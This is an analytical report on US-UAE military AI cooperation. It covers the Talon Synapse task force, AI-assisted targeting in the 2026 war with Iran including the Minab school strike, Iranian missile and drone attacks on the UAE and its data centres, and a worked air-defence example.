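The largest change came on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for cooperation on advanced technology, and plans for an AI campus with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

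The size of a data centre is usually given in units of electric power because power limits how many chips it can run. At five gigawatts, the full campus would have more than eleven times the UAE's entire data-centre capacity in 2024, which Khazna put at 429 megawatts. It would also use nearly all the spare generating capacity that the consultancy PwC expected the country to have in 2030.

The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave a smaller near-term figure of 200 megawatts, planned for 2026. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners.

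Under the plan's conditions, the governments would tighten checks on customers' identities and reserve the computers for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. They also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the deal and track its progress, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). US Defense Department officials took part in the group's first meeting, in March 2026. AGSI reads this as a sign that military cooperation is developing alongside commercial cooperation.

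The partnership was a civilian arrangement, and its announced terms did not set aside computing power for either military. Using the campus for Talon Synapse would require a further decision, which neither government has announced.

### What each government wanted

American officials wanted the UAE to build its AI industry on American technology. Lutnick said US companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region, and presented the deal as a step towards US dominance in AI. The UAE would also invest in the United States, which promised in return to make that investment easier. Lutnick also said the agreement had strong guarantees against the diversion of US technology.

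The Emirati aims partly overlapped with these. Tahnoon spoke of making the UAE a hub for advanced research. Officials told the CSIS researchers that they wanted AI to provide 20 per cent of the country's non-oil economy by 2031. They also wanted a better place in the US export rules, which put the UAE in a restricted category with Yemen and Pakistan. One official complained of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". Washington removed the UAE from that category in July 2026.

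Control over technology and data was the most likely source of friction between the two countries. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the Emirati president, said in October 2024 that the UAE would use American technology while building its own AI platforms, "something that we control, we own". G42 executives said that their cloud system, built on Microsoft's, encrypted Emirati data so that a foreign government could obtain the files but not read them. They meant this to include the United States, whose laws can require American cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad.

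It is reasonable for a country to want this, and American agencies protect their own data in much the same way. But it is awkward for a joint military team, whose work depends on each side giving the other access to some of its data.

The defence aims were more traditional. In the 2024 joint statement, Biden committed the United States to the UAE's security and to helping it obtain the capabilities to defend itself. The UAE discussed investing more in American defence systems and joint research and development. American officials wanted a capable partner that would help patrol the region and whose equipment worked with their own.

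### The May letter of intent and the missing later agreement

On 16 May, the day after the AI announcement, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Mohammed Al Mazrouei, the Emirati minister of state for defence affairs, signed a letter of intent on a "comprehensive" Major Defense Partnership. In it, the two sides agreed to develop a "structured roadmap" for military cooperation, capability development and long-term alignment. Letters of intent usually leave binding terms for later.

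Published accounts differ on how firmly the two sides committed to the next step. They agreed to "explore a phased framework" in the American version, as reported by the National Guard, and to "collaborate on" one in The National's *UAE Defence Ministry signs military partnership with US* (2025). The difference may be an editor's or translator's choice, but "explore" commits the Pentagon to less.

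Hegseth also announced that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that gets commercial technology to troops quickly, would work with the Tawazun Council, the UAE's defence acquisitions authority, on joint research and development and industrial ties. Of the 2025 agreements, this is the most obvious institutional precedent for Talon Synapse. Central Command did not mention either organisation when it announced the task force, so a direct connection is possible but unconfirmed.

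The UAE Embassy describes the letter as establishing "the foundation" for the partnership and mentions no later agreement that completed it. Breaking Defense's headline called the letter an agreement "formalizing" the partnership, but it was not a treaty-like document with detailed terms.

The Commerce Department gave a different date in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), writing that the United States designated the UAE in September 2024 and "concluded a framework agreement" on defence trade and on making the two militaries' systems work together. It gave no title, separate date or terms for the agreement. The phrase could refer to an unpublished document or, more loosely, to that month's joint statement. There is no public text of a later formal agreement, so claims about what the partnership obliges either side to do should be treated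 cautiously.

India received the same status in 2016, which led to licence-free access to a wide range of controlled military and civilian technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). This suggests that the UAE hoped for comparable access, which it did not have at the end of 2025.

### Cooper's meeting and the first chip approvals

Cooper made his first official visit to the UAE as head of Central Command in September 2025 and met Tahnoon and Lt. Gen. Al Mazrouei, according to AGSI, which traces the origins of Talon Synapse to that trip. The date fits CENTCOM's mention of talks in 2025, which gave no month, but there is no public record of the conversations, so the idea may have come up in September or at another meeting that year.

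Cooper also launched his Rapid Employment Joint Task Force in September. On 25–26 September, American and Emirati defence officials met in Abu Dhabi for their regular military dialogue and discussed how to develop the new link between the Defense Innovation Unit and Tawazun. They also promised to sign a statement of intent on special forces, according to *U.S. and UAE Conduct 9th Joint Military Dialogue*, a release from the US Department of War (the name the Defense Department had adopted earlier that month). The release does not mention a joint AI unit, so if Cooper and Tahnoon had already discussed one, it was not on the public agenda.

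Chip exports moved more slowly than the May announcements had suggested. The best-known figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips a year from 2025 to 2027, came from a preliminary agreement, which did not license any shipments. The Commerce Department's May announcement did not specify a number of chips.

The Commerce Department announced on 19 November 2025 that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is 7 per cent of one year's preliminary total. AGSI reports that the authorisation came in October, but this is doubtful, as October may be the date of earlier approvals for American companies. The US had already licensed advanced chips for Microsoft's site in the UAE in 2024, but the November approval newly allowed G42, the company at the centre of the China dispute, to receive them itself.

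The 35,000 chips were approved for purchase, but the approval does not show how many were running in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2025.

On 2 November, the two countries signed a memorandum on energy and AI during US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's visit to Abu Dhabi, according to *UAE President receives Chair of US National Energy Dominance Council* (2025) on the UAE President's website. It is unclear whether this was the AI memorandum that Biden and Sheikh Mohamed had ordered 14 months earlier. Burgum was responsible for land and energy, and the military team that Cooper and Tahnoon had discussed would need its own memorandum.

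## AI in US operations against Iran in 2026

Central Command used AI in a large war before it announced Talon Synapse. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026, and its main phase lasted 38 days. The campaign is the best guide to what the command means by "intelligence support", the first of the task force's listed areas of work. Much of that support was sorting and summarising data, but it also included listing bombing targets.

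Cooper discussed the use of AI against Iran in a five-minute recording on 11 March, U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). His forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then. He said AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". At a Pentagon briefing during the later ceasefire, he said humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

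Both assurances can be true even if the human review is careless, because an officer who approves a target after only a glance still makes the final decision.

### Maven and the systems around it

Cooper did not name any AI system in the recording. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed to a House subcommittee in May that two of his office's systems had supported Epic Fury since February (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). They were the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to view intelligence and plan strikes, and the War Data Platform, which puts the military's records into usable form.

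Maven started in 2017 as Project Maven, a team of about 45 people who wanted software to find objects in drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the footage. The team learned that even a very good detector did little to help an analyst who had to switch between eight unconnected screens. It sent engineers to work beside the analysts, and the project grew into a single program for planning operations. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds the current version.

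In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Few small military technology projects reach that status, and Maven needed most of a decade and the help of a large contractor to do so.

The evidence on Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, is less firm because it comes from news reports. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described its role as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, a technology news site, claimed that Claude, operating inside Maven, had suggested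 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this probably credits the language model with the output of the whole system.

It is also unclear how long Claude remained in use. Shortly before Cooper's recording, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the terms of use for its technology, and the company had sued.

### From raw data to a decision

The work begins with combining data. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. They include satellite images, drone video, radar and written intelligence reports. During the war, Stanley's staff added new feeds of intercepted signals and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Combining the data means tying each item to a place and time, so that a radar track, a photograph and an intercepted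 call about the same truck appear together on one map.

Software trained on labelled pictures then marks objects in a new image that resemble, say, a missile launcher. It will miss some launchers and mark some ordinary trucks, so its output is a list of places worth checking.

Albergotti reported that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike would need. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said that the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

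Finally, people review the candidates and a commander decides, but the process depends on the target. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would normally recheck each site in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer computer image analysis.

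For a fixed site, the software starts from a label that a person may have entered many years earlier. A launcher is recognizable from above, but a school and a barracks can both look like plain rectangular buildings.

Some of the work had no direct link to targets. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) that Maven can summarise large collections of intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. It also lets staff without programming skills build simple applications, which is the sort of work a small team like Talon Synapse could most easily do. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what users had produced during the war.

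### The figures and who supplied them

Almost all the published figures come from officials who run or use these systems. Cooper gave the Senate the campaign totals in *Statement for the Record* (2026). The best-known staffing figure comes from an earlier Army demonstration. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), traces the military's enthusiasm for Maven to that demonstration.

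| Measure | Figure | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | About 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley |
| Strikes and flights | Over 13,500 strikes and 10,200 sorties | Cooper |
| Time to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region | Down from weeks to hours | Stanley |
| People using Maven | Over 50,000 across the US military | Stanley |
| Peak daily use of generative AI in Maven | About 20 billion tokens | Pentagon spokesperson, to Breaking Defense |
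| Staff needed for targeting in an Army corps | 20 with Maven, against 2,000 in 2003 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |

US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley told Congress that his teams had "enabled" these strikes, which could mean anything from finding a hidden launcher to showing a well-known airfield on a map. The Pentagon has not published how many of the targets AI found first, so the total is a better measure of the war's size than of AI's contribution.

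The claims about speed are also imprecise. Stanley's statement says targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and, a page later, from weeks to hours. He may have meant different stages, since searching a database can take seconds while getting several headquarters to agree on a plan takes hours. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent checking a target.

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Twenty billion tokens in a day across 50,000 users would average 400,000 each. That is more than the 250,000 that Breaking Defense gives for a heavy individual user, so much of the traffic probably came from software processing documents automatically. The volume shows that the military relied heavily on these models at the peak, but it doesn't measure the quality of the results.

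The 2,000-to-20 comparison covers targeting work, not the whole intelligence staff, at an Army corps that was not part of Central Command. Talon Synapse also has about 20 people, but that is a coincidence. The Army's 20 used a finished system, while the task force is supposed to develop applications.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southeastern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN article carried by KEYT.

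President Trump at first blamed Iran for the incident. Cooper testified that it "correlated" with an American attack, but the US military had not formally accepted responsibility as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

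Within two weeks, a preliminary US inquiry had traced the error to Central Command's use of target coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person familiar with the finding cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The military's target-development software displayed those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

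The role of AI is still disputed. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed the people who had built the target lists.

In a later Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the military's internal review said that the military's records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out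 the strike.

These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake and left it uncorrected for years, and Maven passed it on as a recommendation. If so, the software worked roughly as its designers intended, but from a bad record. It is unclear whether staff would have examined the site more closely if a colleague had made the recommendation, or if they had had more time. The answer is probably in the military's investigation, which the public has not seen.

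The investigators finished two early phases within about a week, and an independent inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to a need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and had several layers. Cooper said in May that the work was nearly finished, according to ScheerPost (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators demanded on 13 July that the full report and a public version be provided within a week.

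That deadline passed too. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

By then, Central Command had changed its procedures. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, The Yeshiva World reported in September. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more public information to its checks and tightened its reviews before strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so people have to act on its flags and fix the records.

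### The rules in force

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in war, governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It does not obviously cover a program like Maven. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon may have revised that wording since.

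Maven is a decision-support tool, meaning that it makes recommendations and a person decides. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation and does not specify what evidence a reviewer should examine. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026), but that statement does not explain what a proper review involves either. Lawmakers' worry about missing guardrails is reasonable on this point.

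The Department of War's current AI strategy dates from 12 January 2026 and is mainly about speed. In *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department promises to "eliminate legacy bureaucratic blockers" and bring the most advanced AI into every area of the military's work. Stanley's office had started seven projects under the strategy by May. One develops partly autonomous drone swarms, another simulates combat to improve how people and machines work together, and two aim to remove barriers between military and intelligence data. The strategy could also improve accuracy, since better links between databases might have helped at Minab.

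The Trump administration has weakened separate arrangements for protecting civilians. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), but the legal duties remained. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm policy, parts of which Congress had made mandatory, ScheerPost reported.

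Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026) and Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026). Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the Minab school before the strike, and linked their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Finding such buildings was part of the programme's purpose, though a larger team might still have missed one among thousands.

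No US rule requires the military to stop using an AI system after it has contributed to a serious strike on civilians. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes such a rule, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Aviation regulators can similarly ground a type of aircraft after a crash. An air force in the middle of a war would lose much more from a pause, but it could pause only one of the system's functions, such as recommending fixed targets.

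The international law of war applies whatever software a military uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take them. An honest mistake is not automatically a crime. But according to an analysis in Lawfare, a mistake would not excuse the military if it had failed to keep its lists of protected sites up to date, and individuals who acted recklessly enough could be guilty of a war crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

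### Does fast review become a formality?

The military argues that people already make deadly mistakes and that software can catch some of them. Stanley told a conference in May that humans and machines both err when they work alone, so he wanted "the best human-machine team possible". Machines would process the data quickly, and people would supply context and legal judgement.

Minab gives this argument some support. Public information showed that the building was a school, and satellite images showed the new wall and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI could have found these clues by examining the images more closely or doing a simple internet search. Central Command evidently saw some merit in the idea, since its changes to Maven had much the same aim.

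That argument leaves out the earlier warnings. If CNN's sources are right, staff had already received software warnings that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead anyway. An extra alert helps only if somebody has the time and authority to stop a strike in response.

The Opinio Juris post *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the bad intelligence on Minab, but argues that AI moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, makes the related argument that "human error" is hard to separate from AI when the software shapes what the humans see.

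People tend to check a system less when it is usually right, a well-known habit that psychologists call automation bias. Jack Shanahan, who served 36 years in the US military and was the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article that staff could rely too heavily on the software's output and cut short their own checks.

The best evidence that this happened comes from Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review and described overconfidence inside Central Command. But they were anonymous, they described only some of the staff, and the published examples concern one strike.

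The number of strikes is weaker evidence of rushed review than critics sometimes suggest. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 340 targets a day would take about 57 hours of work, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. Central Command had far more staff than that, and analysts had studied many of the fixed sites for years. But there were many more strikes on the first day, and ten minutes might not be enough to notice that a barracks had become a school. The command has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, which would be better evidence than anything now public.

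It would also help to know the rate of mistakes, but nobody outside the military knows it, and perhaps nobody inside does. Cooper told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". That figure counts investigations, not mistakes. An official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran to reach the one remaining specialist, who had not finished those from Yemen. With so few people investigating, the count would be expected to be low even if mistakes were common.

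Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare worked but how to extend it to three million users. His evidence shows that the tools let the military plan and strike faster, but not that they made the strikes more accurate. Critics have not shown that the tools made the strikes less accurate.

### What does not follow for Talon Synapse

Neither government has said that Talon Synapse will select targets, and no published account reports that it will. AGSI discusses the task force and the targeting tools used in Epic Fury as parts of one shift in how the United States fights, but it does not say that the task force will help choose targets. The shared phrase "intelligence support" is weak evidence of a targeting role, because it could equally describe a program that summarises reports for a watch officer.

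The unit's work may come close to targeting, since the same detection software can be used for a warning or a strike. It is also unsettled who would be responsible for an error in a jointly built tool.

There is also no public evidence that the task force uses Maven or that its Emirati members can see any part of it. The Pentagon does share some systems with foreign partners, including a digital workspace built by Stanley's office and US European Command. The United States, NATO and the European Union use the workspace to coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine, and it also hosts the War Data Platform. Giving partners access to live targeting data would be a much bigger step than sharing a workspace for this kind of support work.

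## Iranian attacks on the UAE and the country's own military AI

By 8 April 2026, when a ceasefire began, the Emirati Ministry of Defence had counted 2,819 Iranian missiles and drones aimed at the UAE. These attacks are the most likely reason why infrastructure protection and regional monitoring are on the task force's list. Central Command has not explained the choice, and the list could be older than the war, since Cooper and Tahnoon first discussed the unit in 2025. But the threat was still current around the time of the announcement. Pavithran's *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* reports that Emirati air defences were in action on 12 July, 16 days earlier.

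### The ministry's count

The ministry published running totals during the war. Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station, carried the first. Later totals appear in Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 10 ballistic missiles, 26 drones* (2026), a later Aletihad report (2026), and Arab Times (2026).

| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones | Term used | Reported by |
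|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 137 | None listed | 209 | Detected | Hit 96.7 |
| 3 March | 186 | 8 | 812 | Detected | Binnie |
| 12 March | 278 | 15 | 1,540 | Repelled | Aletihad |
| 9 April | 537 | 26 | 2,256 | Engaged | Aletihad |
| 4 May | 549 | 29 | 2,260 | Intercepted | Arab Times |

More than a third of these weapons arrived in the first four days, at about 250 a day. On 12 March the ministry counted 36 that day. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) credits US and Israeli strikes with weakening Iran's ability to retaliate. Iran may also have been saving its stock, because it still launched 52 in the 24 hours before the ministry's statement of 8 April.

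The later totals almost certainly include weapons that got through, although The National's *Live updates* (2026) describes them as successful interceptions. A more detailed count in Aletihad, whose casualty figures date it to shortly before 12 March, lists 1,475 drones detected, 1,385 intercepted and 90 that fell inside the country. If the 1,540 drones "repelled" by 12 March were all interceptions, air defences would have had to shoot down another 155 within a few days, yet they faced only 26 on 12 March. If the 1,540 were drones detected, the increase would be 65, which is much more plausible.

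By the same count, drones were harder to stop than ballistic missiles. About 6 per cent of the drones landed on Emirati territory, compared with 2 of the 262 missiles. The defences destroyed 241 missiles, and the other 19 fell into the sea. If the drone figure stayed at 6 per cent, roughly 140 had landed by early May, but the ministry's later totals do not include the number that landed.

The ceasefire mostly held for the UAE until 4 May, when Iran launched 12 ballistic missiles, 3 cruise missiles and 4 drones. The ministry had counted no other weapons since 9 April, as its totals rose by only those 19. By then the attacks had killed 13 people and injured 227.

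Smaller attacks continued into the summer. On 18 August, two ballistic missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea, according to Pavithran's *UAE Defence Ministry*. On 31 August, around when the task force appears to have launched, the Emirati air force intercepted a drone over the country's waters, according to ABC News's *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* (2026). The ministry denied Iranian media reports of a missile attack on Al Minhad air base in Dubai that day, according to Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026).

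These totals exclude cyberattacks, which are much harder to count because an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. A former senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that Iranian cyberattacks on the task force's networks were inevitable.

### Oil, gas and ports

Some of the worst damage was to the energy industry. In March a drone strike started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex, and the state oil company shut the refinery there, which can process 922,000 barrels a day. Drones also hit Fujairah and interrupted oil loading. Fujairah lies outside the Strait of Hormuz, so the UAE can export oil from it when the strait is closed. The owner of an aluminium plant near Khalifa port said repairs could take a year.

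Successful interceptions also caused damage. On 8 April, falling debris started fires at the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi, injured three people and led the authorities to suspend operations, The National reported. The Dubai government also blamed debris for a fire at Jebel Ali port on 1 March. It is therefore better to intercept over the sea than over a gas plant, and a few minutes of extra warning can make that possible.

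A statement on the UAE Embassy's website, *UAE condemns terrorist targeting of Barakah Plant perimeter*, concerns the country's only nuclear power station. The title does not name the attacker.

### Amazon's data centres

Iran also hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business of the American company Amazon. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", physically separate data centres that back each other up. The UAE region has three.

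Objects struck one Amazon Web Services (AWS) zone in the UAE at about 16.30 local time on 1 March and started a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). The next morning AWS announced that another zone had lost power. About 60 services failed at first, 404 Media reported. AWS then confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

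Many customers' backup plans failed when two zones went down at once, as TeleGeography explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The plans assumed that the zones would fail independently, which is not the case when one country is attacking both. If failures were independent and each zone had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, both would fail together in only one month in 10,000.

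How long the outage lasted depends on which data a customer had lost:

- On 30 April, two months after the strikes, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).
- On 15 September AWS said it could not restore anything stored only in the first zone it had lost, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. For those customers the loss was permanent.
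- AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two Emirati zones, according to a notice on StatusGator's *Cloud Service Status*. Most customers had resumed work by moving to other regions.

AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline by September, with damage in several zones. AWS had first reported only one near miss. Either later attacks added to the damage or the company initially underestimated it.

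The evidence on other American companies is more limited. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on 2 April that it had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and an Oracle building there suffered minor damage within days. It is unclear whether that building contained a data centre.

By September the UAE was considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Many AWS customers could protect their data more cheaply by keeping a second copy in another country, which requires no AI. Governments and armed forces are often unwilling to store sensitive data abroad, so they have more reason to want better warning of attacks and stronger buildings.

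### What the UAE did in the war

Unlike its defence of its own territory, the UAE's part in attacking Iran is neither public nor well documented. DefenseScoop lists joint strikes on Iran's weapons among the UAE's contributions, along with supplying intelligence, acting against Iranian networks inside the country and helping to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Breaking Defense writes more cautiously that the UAE "reportedly" carried out airstrikes.

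The caution is justified because the main evidence comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources. On 11 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had secretly carried out strikes on Iran, including one on an oil refinery on Lavan Island in early April. The UAE had not confirmed the report and Reuters could not verify it, according to Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026). AFP could not verify it either, according to L'Orient Today's *UAE attacked Iran last month, WSJ reports*.

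On 29 May the newspaper reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of strikes in coordination with the United States and Israel, from near the start of the war until the day after the ceasefire announcement. According to Ynet's summary of the report, the targets included Bandar Abbas, the islands of Qeshm and Abu Musa, and a petrochemical complex at Asaluyeh that the UAE attacked together with Israel.

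H.A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, told the newspaper that Abu Dhabi had not confirmed "what they have targeted, or even if they have targeted", as quoted in RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026). He had nevertheless expected Gulf states to become more involved in the fighting. Independent researchers also spotted Mirage jets and Wing Loong II drones over Iran. The UAE flies both, as do other countries in the region, but the sightings and the newspaper's detailed list of targets together make it probable that the UAE carried out some strikes. The number of strikes and how closely they were coordinated are less certain.

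If the reports are right, the two militaries planned attacks together before they announced a joint software team. That would make sharing some sensitive information a smaller step. The joint planning may also help explain why Washington reportedly eased export controls for the UAE in July as a reward for its support.

### One drone, from detection to interception

A hypothetical drone attack shows what AI could do to protect infrastructure. The drone is flying towards a gas plant on the Emirati coast, 50 metres above the sea and at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of an Iranian Shahed. The sensor and traffic figures in this example are invented, but the steps are standard.

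**Detection.** Radar cannot detect targets far beyond the horizon. Its maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres. For a radar on a 20-metre mast this gives 47 kilometres, or nearly 16 minutes of warning. But a small drone returns a faint signal that is easily lost among reflections from the waves. If the radar detects it only at 15 kilometres, the defenders have five minutes. A model trained on recordings of real drones could recognise the signal sooner, and every extra kilometre would give the defenders another 20 seconds.

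Two radars now report an object, at positions 400 metres apart, and the operators need to know whether they are looking at one drone or two. Suppose the typical error is 150 metres for one radar and 200 for the other. The typical error in the gap between their positions is then √(150² + 200²), or 250 metres. A gap of 400 metres is only 1.6 times that, well within what one object could produce, so the software merges the tracks. It then averages the positions, giving the better radar more weight, which reduces the typical error to 120 metres.

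Two operators comparing screens by telephone might need a minute for this, and the drone would fly three kilometres in that time. Software needs a fraction of a second. The arithmetic is decades old and hardly counts as AI. Machine learning is more useful for harder matches, such as deciding whether a radar track, a camera image and the sound of an engine belong to the same object. If the system mistakes two drones flying close together for one, the defenders may send only one interceptor and let the other drone through.

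The software must now classify each track as an attack drone or something harmless, such as a bird, helicopter, fishing boat or hobby aircraft. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of attack drones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless tracks. The UAE faced 26 attack drones on 12 March. On a day with that many drones and 1,000 harmless tracks, the software would flag about 25 of the drones and miss one. It would also raise 20 false alarms, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

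On a quiet day like 31 August, with one real drone, the same software would still raise 20 false alarms. Operators who had dismissed 20 warnings might well dismiss the next one. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the software would miss more real drones. A missed drone could shut a refinery, while a false alarm could close an airport or, at worst, lead someone to fire on a civilian aircraft. The right threshold therefore depends on what is nearby, and people have to choose it.

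**Assigning an interceptor.** Suppose a crew faces two drones with a gun that can reach only drone A and a missile battery that can reach either. If the crew fires the missile at A because it appeared first, it has nothing left that can reach B. It is better to use the gun on A and the missile on B. A person can see this at once with two drones, but not with 80 drones and 30 launchers that have different ranges and ammunition stocks. Software can compare the options in seconds and account for where the debris would fall. An officer would then approve or reject the plan.

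Central Command's list for Talon Synapse fits the first three steps better than the last, since it includes monitoring and protection but not weapons. There is no public evidence that the unit is working on air defence. If it is, merging data would be a sensible place to start, because equipment from many makers rarely shares data easily. The UAE's defences include American Patriot and THAAD missiles, South Korean and Israeli systems and the Russian Pantsir.

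The UAE could also contribute recordings of more than 2,000 real drone attacks, which the United States would find hard to obtain elsewhere. Test ranges cannot reproduce that variety, and recordings of the drones that got through would be particularly useful for finding weaknesses. US forces in the region presumably have their own recordings, though Emirati sensors would have recorded many of the drones from other angles. Neither government has said that the task force will receive this data.

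### Emirati products and plans

The UAE's air defences have the best public combat record of any Emirati system, and they are mostly foreign. How much AI the UAE used to run them is unknown. Most of the country's own military AI is known only from announcements.

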